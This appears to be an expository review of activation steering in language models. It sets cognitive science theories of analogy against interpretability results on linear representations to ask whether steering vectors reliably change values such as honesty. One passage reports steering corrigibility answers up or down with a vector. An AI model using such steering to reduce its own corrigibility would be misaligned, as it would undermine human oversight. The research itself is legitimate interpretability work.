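# Whether linear relational structure in language models supports reliable steering of values

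## Steering vectors, analogies and what makes a concept relational

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers have built steering vectors for topics and moods, and for traits that matter to AI safety, such as flattery of the user, refusal of harmful requests and honesty.

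A steering vector for honesty is usually made by subtracting the model's internal state on a dishonest example from its state on an honest one. The difference should capture what distinguishes the two, so adding it to the model's state on a new case should make the result more honest. In the 1970s, psychologists proposed that people solve word analogies ("king is to queen as man is to what?") by the same arithmetic. Other psychologists soon objected that this arithmetic captures how things resemble each other but not how they are related. The objection matters for steering because many values are relations. A steering vector that captures a relation should work on cases that look nothing like the examples used to make it, but one that captures only what those examples looked like will fail on such cases, perhaps without anyone noticing.

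### From activations to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector, using information from that token and earlier ones, and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model uses the activation at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every possible next token.

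Since each layer only adds to the running total, a researcher can add a vector to it too. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the activations of a new prompt before the remaining layers ran. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings did even better, though by a cruder measure. At the best layer, more than 90% of steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. These examples are somewhat selected, because Turner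 and colleagues tried various pairs until they found ones that worked. They also list vectors that failed.

A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. "Love" and "Hate", for example, differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the words that usually appear near them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs in their method, contrastive activation addition. Later papers often cite this work under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.

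1. Write contrastive pairs, meaning pairs of inputs that should differ only in the trait of interest. Each pair is one two-option question, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once with the letter of the opposite answer.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activation at the answer letter, at one layer.
3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, and average the differences.
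4. Multiply the average by a coefficient and add it, at the chosen layer, to every position after the user's prompt while the model writes its reply.

In symbols, with h⁺ for activations on positive examples, h⁻ for activations on negative ones, and h for the activation on a new input:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the mean-difference vector. For paired data, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses the same form with a different baseline. It subtracts the average activation on a sample of training data from the average on a target dataset, then adds the resulting vector at one layer and only at the final token.

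The formula doesn't specify the layer or the coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on 50 held-out questions and kept the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. They capped the coefficient because large values made the text worse. Within those limits, the effects were often large. On questions about corrigibility (for instance, whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang), the larger model gave the compliant answer an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the same kind of test, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 unsteered, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

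A steering vector's meaning depends on what survives averaging. Panickssery and colleagues reason that, because only the answer letter varies within a pair, everything else cancels. Suppose the difference for pair i has the form r + sᵢ, where r is the part that belongs to the trait and sᵢ is whatever else differs in that pair. If the sᵢ point in scattered directions, averaging over many pairs shrinks them and leaves r. If they share a direction, averaging preserves it along with r. The answer letter is the clearest example. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by whether the letter is A or B, while separation by behaviour emerges only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the smaller model, it appears suddenly at layer 10. A dataset in which the honest option was always A would yield a vector containing a good deal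 of "A rather than B". Balancing the letters removes this problem, but honest options may also be longer, more hedged or more formal than dishonest ones, and researchers can balance only the features they think of.

### The parallelogram rule

Turner and colleagues name arithmetic on word vectors as a forerunner of their method. The arithmetic itself goes back to Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, who treated concepts as points in a space where similar concepts lie close together. To solve "A is to B as C is to what?", they proposed, a person locates an ideal point I that lies in the same direction and at the same distance from C as B does from A:

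I = C + (B − A)

The person then tends to pick the available answer nearest to I. A, B, C and I form the corners of a parallelogram, which gives the rule its name. The difference B − A is the pair's offset. In a toy example, Rumelhart and Abrahamson put eight kinship terms on the corners of a cube. For "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?", the rule puts I exactly on the corner for "aunt".

To test the theory properly, they used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how dissimilar each pair was. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" (cow ranked first). The answer nearest the ideal point received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. That is a good result for such a simple theory, but the animals varied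 along only a few dimensions, and the only relation students had to understand was how one animal differed from another.

Steering has the same form. The average dishonest example takes the place of A, the average honest example that of B, and the new input that of C. With α = 1, the steered activation h′ is the ideal point. In the word puzzle, someone then looks up the nearest available answer, whereas in the model the remaining layers compute a reply from h′ itself. This could make steering more tolerant of error than a word analogy, since many points near h′ may lead to the same good behaviour. It could also make steering more brittle, since addition can land on a point that no ordinary text would produce and that the later layers were not trained to handle.

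Rumelhart and Abrahamson's rule also predicts that people will answer two different analogies alike if they share an ideal point, because only the ideal point and the available answers matter. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" make such a pair, and a second experiment using twelve of these pairs supported the theory. This was a bold prediction about people, but the equivalent result in steering follows from arithmetic, because the next layer at a steered position receives the sum h′ with no record of the pairs behind it. Later layers can act on the relation the researcher had in mind only if it can be recovered from that sum.

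The parallelogram rule has had mixed results in tests on modern word vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions learned from large bodies of text. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) compared the rule with more than 5,000 human judgments of how similar the relations in two word pairs were. It covered ten types of relation and found that the rule matched the judgments for some types but not others. The judgments also violated symmetry and the triangle inequality, which any ordinary measure of distance must satisfy. Later work by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found that a preference for words similar to C predicted the full spread of people's answers better than the parallelogram rule did.

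However, people may just be poor at producing good analogies. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models and recruited 390 people to rate human and machine answers to a large share of them. The raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the preferred answers fitted the parallelogram more closely. So the rule seems to describe the analogies people accept as good better than the ones they produce. Liu and colleagues measured the fit in GloVe, a separate and older set of word vectors, so their result does not show whether language models solve analogies by addition inside their own activations. The standard tests of the rule also have known faults. For example, they often produce the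 right answer only because the scoring excludes the three words in the question.

### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that points in a space are a poor basis for explaining analogy. Her alternative starts by distinguishing attributes from relations. In the notation of *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), an attribute takes one argument, as in YELLOW(sun), and a relation takes two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation takes whole statements as arguments, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]. On this theory, an analogy carries relations from a familiar domain to a new one and leaves the attributes behind. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as good if they weren't. Likewise, "3 is to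 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

Two cases have surface similarity when their features, wording or format are alike, and relational similarity when their parts are related to one another in similar ways, whatever those parts are. Either kind of similarity can occur without the other.

Teachers often explain electric current by comparing it to water in pipes, and the comparison illustrates the theory's constraints on a good mapping. A pump maintains a pressure difference, which makes water flow, and a narrow stretch of pipe reduces the flow. Likewise, a battery maintains a voltage, which makes current flow, and a resistor reduces the current. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, give two conditions for structural consistency. Under one-to-one correspondence,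 each element in one domain has at most one partner in the other, so pressure cannot stand for voltage in one sentence and current in the next. Under parallel connectivity, matching relations must have matching arguments in the same roles. "Pressure causes flow" therefore pairs with "voltage causes current", and a mapping that produced "current causes voltage" would be inconsistent because it puts the right terms in the wrong roles.

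These two conditions still leave many relations that could be mapped, most of them uninteresting. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as cause, over relations that stand alone. In the comparison between the solar system and the atom, "the sun is more massive than the planet" carries over and "the sun is hotter than the planet" does not. Both relate the same two objects, but only mass belongs to the system of forces that explains why one body circles the other. Systematicity also makes analogies useful, because a connected system lets a person fill in what is missing. Someone who knows that a narrower pipe cuts the flow, and who has aligned the water and electrical circuits, can guess without being told that a resistor cuts the current. The guess may be wrong, so it needs a separate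 check.

Surface and structure conflict most sharply when the same object appears on both sides of an analogy in different roles. In Gentner and Markman's example, "1 is to 3 as 3 is to 9", the first 3 corresponds to 9 and the second to 1, so the obvious match between the two 3s is wrong.

Gentner wrote in 1983 that spatial models such as Rumelhart and Abrahamson's handle attributes well but are extremely limited in expressing relations. Gentner and Clement (1988) made this criticism more precise in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*. A space can represent LARGER-THAN(hawk, dove) because size is a dimension and the hawk lies further along it. But it has no good way to represent PURSUE(hawk, dove), and it is even less suited to representing a causal link between two events. The offset from dove to hawk represents how hawks differ from doves,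 and it is the same whichever bird is chasing the other.

The complaint fully applies to a map of 30 mammals but applies less well to a language model. An activation comes from a whole passage, including its word order, so "the hawk pursues the dove" and "the dove pursues the hawk" can produce activations that differ across thousands of dimensions. The model's internal state may well represent relations, but that does not settle whether adding one fixed vector can change them. Reversing "the hawk pursues the dove" requires swapping the two birds' roles, and a fixed vector adds the same numbers whichever birds the sentence contains.

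### What people recall and what they judge sound

People respond to both surface and relational similarity, at different moments. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had participants read a large set of stories and later gave them new ones. Some of the new stories shared characters and objects with an earlier story, and others shared its causal plot. Participants wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They and a separate group also rated how well inferences from one story would hold in the other. Recall depended mostly on shared surface features, while the ratings depended on shared relational structure. In a further experiment, participants could pick out the structurally matching story when they had the alternatives in front of them, so they had not forgotten the plots.

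Gick and Holyoak, whose work Gentner and colleagues review, found that people often fail to use a helpful analogy without a hint. They asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different sides. Only about 10% of people solved the puzzle without help. About 30% solved it after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, and about 75% did when also given a hint that the story might help.

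Other researchers dispute how general the surface bias in recall is. Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is an odd task, and that people produce many more analogies when they have an argument to win. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, responds by citing a study by Trench and Minervino that used popular films the participants had already seen. When participants were asked to write a persuasive analogy for a new scenario, 70% used the matching film if the scenario resembled it on the surface, and 30% did if only the underlying situation matched. But *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2020) reports three story-recall experiments in which structural similarity affected recall more than surface similarity.

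Part of the disagreement seems to come from differing views of what counts as a surface similarity. Minervino's *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* found that people recalled distant analogies less often than stories that shared objects and simple first-order relations with the cue, but that the gap disappeared under another condition. Emmanuel Sander's team reviewed about a hundred studies to try to identify when memory favours each kind of cue (summarised in AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*). The bias towards surface matches in recall is probably real in many settings but weaker than the early experiments implied. The finding that people judge an analogy sound when its relations match has been disputed much less.

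This suggests how a test of steering can mislead, though it is not evidence about neural networks. If the test questions share the format and phrasing of the contrastive pairs, a vector that responds to surface similarity will get the same score as one that encodes a relation.

### Honesty, truth and tone

In the narrow sense, a speaker is honest when she believes what she asserts. A fuller account would also have to cover misleading people with sentences one believes. In Gentner's notation, honesty requires that ASSERTS(speaker, p) and BELIEVES(speaker, p) both hold for the same speaker and the same p. Because p can be anything, no list of words or topics marks a sentence as honest.

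A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Suppose Anna believes that a shop closes at five, when it actually closes at six. If she tells a friend that it closes at five, she is honest but wrong. She would be right but dishonest if she said six in the hope of making him late. The words alone do not show whether she is honest or right. Contrastive pairs made from facts that a model knows well, such as the capital of France, do not separate honesty from truth. The true statement in each pair is also the one the model would give if asked neutrally, which is the nearest working substitute for belief, and it is probably the more familiar one. A mean-difference vector from such pairs could therefore represent honesty, truth or familiarity, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not show which. Separating them requires cases where the model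 is mistaken or where someone has instructed it to deceive.

An optimistic tone is closer to an attribute of the text than a relation. A reader can recognize it from words like "promising" and "bright" without knowing who wrote them or what the writer thinks. Whether a forecast is more optimistic than the evidence warrants is a relational question, but it is about the forecast, not the tone. Adding a steering vector should work well for tone. If cheerful passages share features that gloomy ones lack, the average difference between their activations will contain those features, and adding it should make the text more cheerful.

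Some traits are easy to mistake for tone. In one of the sycophancy questions that Panickssery and colleagues used, the user thinks we should eat only dessert. With the vector added, the model called this a great idea. Either agreement with the user's opinion or general enthusiasm would produce that answer. A prompt in which the user calls her own plan terrible would separate the two, since a sycophantic reply would agree with her and an enthusiastic one would praise the plan.

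A single vector might still be able to steer a relational trait. Gentner noted in 1983 that logic lets us rewrite any relation as a one-place predicate, and that what matters for psychology is how a person actually represents it. A network might compare assertion with belief in its early layers, then store the result along one direction as a single flag, HONEST(statement). A vector could set that flag without doing the comparison. If later layers use the flag to choose what to say, setting it would make the model say what it believes. If the flag only records the result and isn't used to choose what to say, or if the vector captures the style of honest text instead, the model may use more phrases like "to be frank" while still asserting things it would otherwise deny.

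There are three competing views of what steering vectors represent. The first is that relations are directions in activation space, or at least linear maps (a matrix and a constant that turn one activation into another), and that a well-made vector for a relation generalises to new cases. The second, more sceptical view is that offsets between vectors mostly record similarity and class membership, so steering works only as far as new inputs resemble the old ones. The third is that models do represent relations, but changing them takes more than adding one vector, because the change has to depend on which items fill which roles. Five questions help to decide among these views. Does a vector for a value push every input the same way? Does it control the value it is named after, or something that value shares with competing values? Do vectors for several values preserve the relations among those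 values, such as which support each other and which conflict? Does an honesty direction track the match between belief and assertion, rather than truth or tone? Does each value vector keep its own effect when someone adds several at once?

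## The view that relations are directions or linear maps

The first view, that a relation is a direction or at least a linear map, gives the most reason to expect steering to work. Most of the evidence for it concerns facts and word meanings, such as which city is the capital of which country, because these are easy to check.

### The linear representation hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gave the standard formal statement of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. The theory relies on counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept, such as gender for "king" and "queen" or language for "king" and "roi". Subtracting the representation of "king" from that of "queen" cancels whatever the two words share,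 such as royalty, so the offset should be parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". Researchers attempt the same thing with whole passages when they build contrastive pairs for honesty, but it is much harder to hold everything else fixed in a passage.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish three claims within this framework: the offsets for a concept all lie in one shared subspace, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three fit together if angles between vectors are measured with what they call the causal inner product. Under this inner product, two concepts are perpendicular if they are causally separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that this means intervening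 on one concept does not affect the distribution of the other. Language and gender are separable, for example, because one can change "king" to "queen" without leaving English. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), adding a vector for one concept would, in the ideal case, leave every separable concept unchanged.

"Linear" can mean several things here, and steering needs the strictest of them. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, separates three meanings. Under linear separability, a flat boundary divides the activations with a property from those without it. This says little about individual offsets, which could cross the boundary at many different angles. A stronger condition is that every counterfactual pair for a concept differs along the same direction v, though perhaps by different amounts.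 The strongest is that every pair differs by exactly the same vector. In symbols, with f(x) for the activation on x, and x′ for its counterfactual partner:

f(x′) − f(x) = αv, where α can vary from pair to pair

f(x′) − f(x) = v, the same for every pair

Contrastive activation addition uses one vector and one coefficient for all inputs, so it assumes something close to the second equation. If only the first holds, a coefficient that suits one prompt will overshoot on another. If the activations are merely separable, the average offset may not describe any individual pair well.

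Some relational properties do lie along a direction. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a small model that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, trained only on records of games of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Probes for the colour of each stone, applied to the model's activations, reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether a stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99%. Unlike colour, "mine" relates the stone to a player. The model therefore appears to have compared each stone's colour with the player's in its early layers and stored the result along a direction. An honesty vector would require a language model to do the same with assertion and belief.

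Lee and colleagues also list linear results for sentiment, political perspective, refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and honesty. But not all features are directions. Models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weaker claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed case was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, feature and dataset.

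They also point out two gaps in the theory. Park and colleagues' proofs cover only the last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers. The evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular is also weaker than it first seemed, because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. A right angle between a vector for honesty and one for politeness would therefore be weak evidence that the model represents the two separately.

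### Relations as linear maps

Park and colleagues treat gender as having two values, so a single direction is enough to get from one to the other. The relation "capital of" has to map each country to a different city, and a matrix is the natural tool for that. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a language model answers questions about such relations by applying an approximately linear map from the subject's activation to the object's.

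Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes with "trumpet". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. The layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s). Hernandez and colleagues approximated it by its tangent, as one does with a curve in school calculus. The derivative of F at a known subject s₀ is a matrix W, which records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Then:

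F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

The researchers computed the matrix W and the constant b for eight examples of a relation and averaged them. The averaged matrix produced a change in the right direction, but too small a one, so they multiplied the matrix by a factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. Because the map comes from the model's own derivatives and no new classifier is trained, it is harder to object that the classifier learned the relation instead of the model.

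Hernandez and colleagues then tested the map in two ways. They applied it to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same top answer as the full model. They also ran it backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the activation o′ for a guitarist and computed the change to s that should produce it:

s′ = s + W†(o′ − o)

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W. If the edited activation makes the model answer "guitar", the map has captured something the model uses. Results varied widely by relation, as these four examples from Hernandez and colleagues show.

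| Relation | Map agrees with the model | Edit produces the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its superlative | 93% | 97% |
| Country to its capital city | 84% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases, and considered only cases where the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on most subjects. The average agreement was 59%, and the average success rate of edits was 81%. The worst failure was the relation between a company and its chief executive. No linear method matched the model on more than 6% of companies, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 of them. The model has this knowledge but retrieves it in a way that a linear map does not describe. They suggest that there may be too many possible names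 for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

These maps support the idea that relations are linear without supporting the simplest form of steering. If o = Ws + b, then the offset from subject to object is

o − s = (W − I)s + b

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The offset is the same for all subjects only if W equals I, or if W differs from I only in ways that make no difference to the subjects in question. Hernandez and colleagues tested that special case by dropping the matrix and adding the average offset to each subject, as the parallelogram rule would. It matched the model less well than the full map for every type of relation. The vector in a successful edit also depends on which answer the researcher is replacing and with what.

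How much the matrix matters depends on the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) applies the same method to a standard set of word analogies. For 14 relations between word forms, such as plurals, the matrix alone agreed with GPT-J 90% of the time, and adding the constant raised this only to 95%. For relations that involve meaning or facts, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full map 61%. Adding a vector reproduced the word forms poorly. But on a question about the colours of things, put to Llama-7b in several languages, adding a vector did better than the matrix, with 45% against 19%. So some relations may be close to a fixed shift while others are not, and a researcher cannot tell which just because the model knows the answers.

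### Which relations are linearly decodable

Failures like the one for chief executives might reflect a weak measurement based on only eight examples. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, used more data for each relation and fitted the map by training. They tested five language models on people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, scoring only subjects left out of training. The map had to use a subject's activation to predict the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the answer. It did better than chance and better than always giving the most common answer in all five categories, with the strongest results for people and the weakest for films. On a separate benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, its top prediction was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

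The same work offers an explanation of why facts might be linear. Suppose the vector for a person is a sum of smaller vectors, such as one for her birthplace and one for her occupation. The rest of the network then needs only a small selector that picks out the part needed to answer a question. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed to store facts this way grows in proportion to R log N for N subjects and R relations, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions per relation.

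Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small models on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects and found the predicted structure. In one test, they froze a trained selector and rewrote the subjects' vectors to encode new facts. The selector retrieved a substantial share of these facts with no further training. This is causal evidence, but only for small models trained on artificial data. For the pretrained language models, they showed only that a trained map can read the answers from the activations, and a model might not retrieve them that way itself.

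*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found that the ease of decoding a relation depends more on the subject than on the relation, as would be expected if subjects carry their attributes. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map matched the model's answers for 87.5% of countries when the relation was "capital city" and for 7.5% of people when it was "father". To explain this difference, Rohweder and colleagues gave the model the prompt "[name] is known for" and used its derivatives to estimate what it could readily output about each subject. They then measured how highly this estimate ranked the answer for a relation that the prompt had not mentioned. Across 28 relations, the ranking predicted the linear map's success with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

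The pattern does not hold for relations with very few or very many possible answers. A map for the gender of a name has only two possible answers, so it can do well even if gender is not what the model most readily associates with the name. Parents and chief executives are almost unique to each subject, and the maps for them do badly even when the answer ranks fairly high. Some apparent successes are also uninformative. When asked where someone studied, the model gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people, and the scoring counts a map that does the same as correct. An earlier study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, which Rohweder and colleagues discuss, found that maps work better when the subject and object often appear together in the model's training data, which explains part of the variation.

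One of Rohweder and colleagues' smaller experiments supports the case for directions. They split the maps for "capital city" and "largest city" into the constant b and the part that depends on the subject, then swapped the parts between maps. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The intact capital map gave the right capital for 12 of them, as did the capital map's constant combined with the largest-city map's subject part. The constant alone never gave the right capital. So the constant seems to specify which relation to use, while the subject part provides information about the country. With only two pairs of relations tested, this is suggestive at best, but it is close to what steering needs, which is one vector that has the same meaning for every subject.

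### Word arithmetic inside a model and outside it

A more direct test applies word analogies to a language model's own activations. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) did this with Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to" and recorded the activation at the word's last token. Then they computed, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether, among the words in the task, Beijing's activation was nearest to the result. On raw activations, the arithmetic gave the right word 47% of the time.

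That accuracy is well above chance, but low for a model that can recall the capitals. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other information in the activations was interfering. The activation for "boat" encodes the word's meaning, but also its spelling, its grammatical category and what it rhymes with, and all of these enter the subtraction. To isolate the meaning, they used attention heads, the components of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They had previously identified concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads, which copy its exact form. A head's weights determine what it reads from an activation and what it writes. Feucht and colleagues added together the weight matrices of the top 80 concept heads and multiplied each activation by the result before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capital cities,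 this matched the model's accuracy when prompted with five worked examples.

The token heads were better for spelling, as in "coding − code + dance = dancing". In both cases, the arithmetic worked equally well after Feucht and colleagues reduced the transformation to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions. The relation between a country and its capital therefore looks like a fairly consistent offset within a small part of the activation, and the rest of the activation obscures that offset. Even there, the arithmetic did badly on many relations in which several words share one answer. It also did badly on opposites, as it must if one offset has to lead both from "possible" to "impossible" and back. When it failed on word forms, the nearest word was often one of those in the question, which is a known weakness of such tests.

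For steering, this suggests that a mean-difference vector may contain a usable relation along with much that is unrelated to it. Restricting the vector to a suitable subspace might remove the unrelated part, although Feucht and colleagues tested words rather than values, and measured nearest neighbours rather than the model's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that models use such offsets themselves. Feucht and colleagues note that Merullo and colleagues found that later layers of GPT2-Medium produce a vector which, when added to the activation for "Poland", leads the model to answer "Warsaw".

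Liu and colleagues confirmed the finding of Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) that resemblance to an analogy's third word predicts the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram rule does. The rule still does fairly well on the most popular answers. The same was true of the language models' answers. Ranking a vocabulary of about 2.2 million words by the parallelogram rule put 78% of human answers and 86% of model answers in the top 0.1%. Ranking by resemblance to the third word put 84% and 89% there.

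In the ratings, however, a closer fit to the parallelogram predicted a larger advantage for a model's answers over human ones, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.2, while resemblance to the third word predicted a slightly smaller advantage. The models led overall because people gave a long tail of weak answers, and the lead vanished when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers on each side. Even in that comparison, the answer that fitted the parallelogram better tended to get the higher rating. This partly counters Peterson and colleagues' pessimism about the parallelogram rule.

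But those parallelograms are in GloVe, outside the models. Liu and colleagues also looked inside the four models whose activations they could access, sampling every fourth layer. Fit to the parallelogram predicted the ratings much less well there, with a coefficient of 0.09 in the best model and 0.04 or less in the other three, compared with 0.19 in GloVe. The models' coefficients fell further when the words appeared in the context of the analogy. Liu and colleagues concluded that models can produce answers that fit a parallelogram without computing one. That conclusion may be premature, because they used raw activations, where Feucht and colleagues found the arithmetic to be unreliable. Repeating the test in a concept subspace would be fairer to the view.

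### Roles, names and the role-swap vector

Everything so far concerns relations that a model learned in training, but values usually depend on relations that a prompt sets up, such as who promised what to whom. Qin, Cohen and Reddy studied such relations in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), which is probably the best evidence for the view. They gave 11 open models, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the prompts implied but did not state. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they were not relying on what they knew about particular people.

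Qin and colleagues combined activations from different prompts, in what they call mosaic experiments, to find out how the models store such relations. In one experiment, they recorded the activations for the Alice prompt and for a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona." They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" and asked the models who Eve's mother was. If the activation at "Eve" carried a tag such as "has mother Daisy", the answer should have been Daisy, but the models answered as if it were Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second mention of Beth was unchanged. Eve had taken Beth's position in the whole family tree. Apparently the activation at a name contains both the name and an abstract role, and the two can be separated.

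Qin and colleagues then asked whether the parts simply add up. In their notation, the activation for a name n in a role r would be

a(n, r) ≈ name(n) + role(r)

If so, moving any person from one role to another should require the same vector, whoever the person is:

δ = role(r₂) − role(r₁)

This applies the parallelogram rule to names and roles instead of word meanings. To estimate δ, the researchers put the same name in a different role in each of two prompts and subtracted the activations, which cancels the name. In a new prompt with different names, they then added δ at one person's name and subtracted it at another's. The models answered as if the two people had swapped roles. This worked in most settings and most models.

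The result answers part of Gentner's objection that a space cannot represent who is pursuing whom. Adding a vector can change the roles, and a vector from one set of names works on another. At least for names, this is transfer based on relational similarity, since nothing about the particular people carries over. However, the experimenters had to add the vector at one name and subtract it at the other. Contrastive activation addition adds the same vector at every position after the prompt, so it cannot treat the two parties differently.

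Chains of relations were less geometric. If each person had a location in an internal map of the family, the activation for Carol would already reflect that she is Alice's granddaughter. Qin and colleagues tested this by replacing Carol's activations with those from a prompt that began "Alice has mother Beth" and continued in the same way. In most cases, the models still answered from the original first sentence. They seem to store each stated link separately and work out the longer relationship when asked about it, though some family-tree results did not fit this pattern. A researcher looking for a "granddaughter" direction to steer at Carol's name would therefore often not find one.

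### What the view predicts for values

If the strict form of the view holds for a value such as honesty, the offsets between honest and dishonest versions of a passage should be nearly parallel and about equally long, whether the passage is about tax returns or chess. Adding one vector with one coefficient should then steer the model towards honesty on every input, including inputs unlike the contrastive pairs. It should also work when truth and belief differ, provided that the pairs differed only in honesty.

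The predictions about several values at once depend on which of them are causally separable. One can be honest in a formal or a casual style, so vectors for honesty and formality should be perpendicular, and adding both should give both effects. Honesty and kindness are independent in most conversations, but not when a friend asks about a bad haircut, so the hypothesis does not imply that adding the vector for one will leave the other unchanged. Park and colleagues' proofs also do not establish the natural extension that values which support each other have vectors pointing in similar directions and values which conflict have vectors pointing apart.

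Many values also lack the clear opposite that the original theory requires. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to the many concepts that have no natural contrast. The opposite of honesty is dishonesty, but respect for tradition could contrast with rebellion, novelty or indifference, and each choice would give a different mean-difference vector under the same name.

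If relations are linear maps rather than fixed directions, the predictions for steering are weaker. Suppose a matrix W and a constant vector b turn the activation h on a dishonest passage into the activation on its honest counterpart. The correct change to h is then (W − I)h + b, while the mean-difference vector is (W − I)h̄ + b, where h̄ is the average activation over the dishonest examples. The two differ by (W − I)(h − h̄). This error is zero when h equals h̄ and tends to grow as h moves away from h̄ in directions that W changes. A steering vector could therefore fail on unfamiliar cases even if the model represented honesty in a perfectly linear way.

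## The view that vector offsets record similarity and class membership

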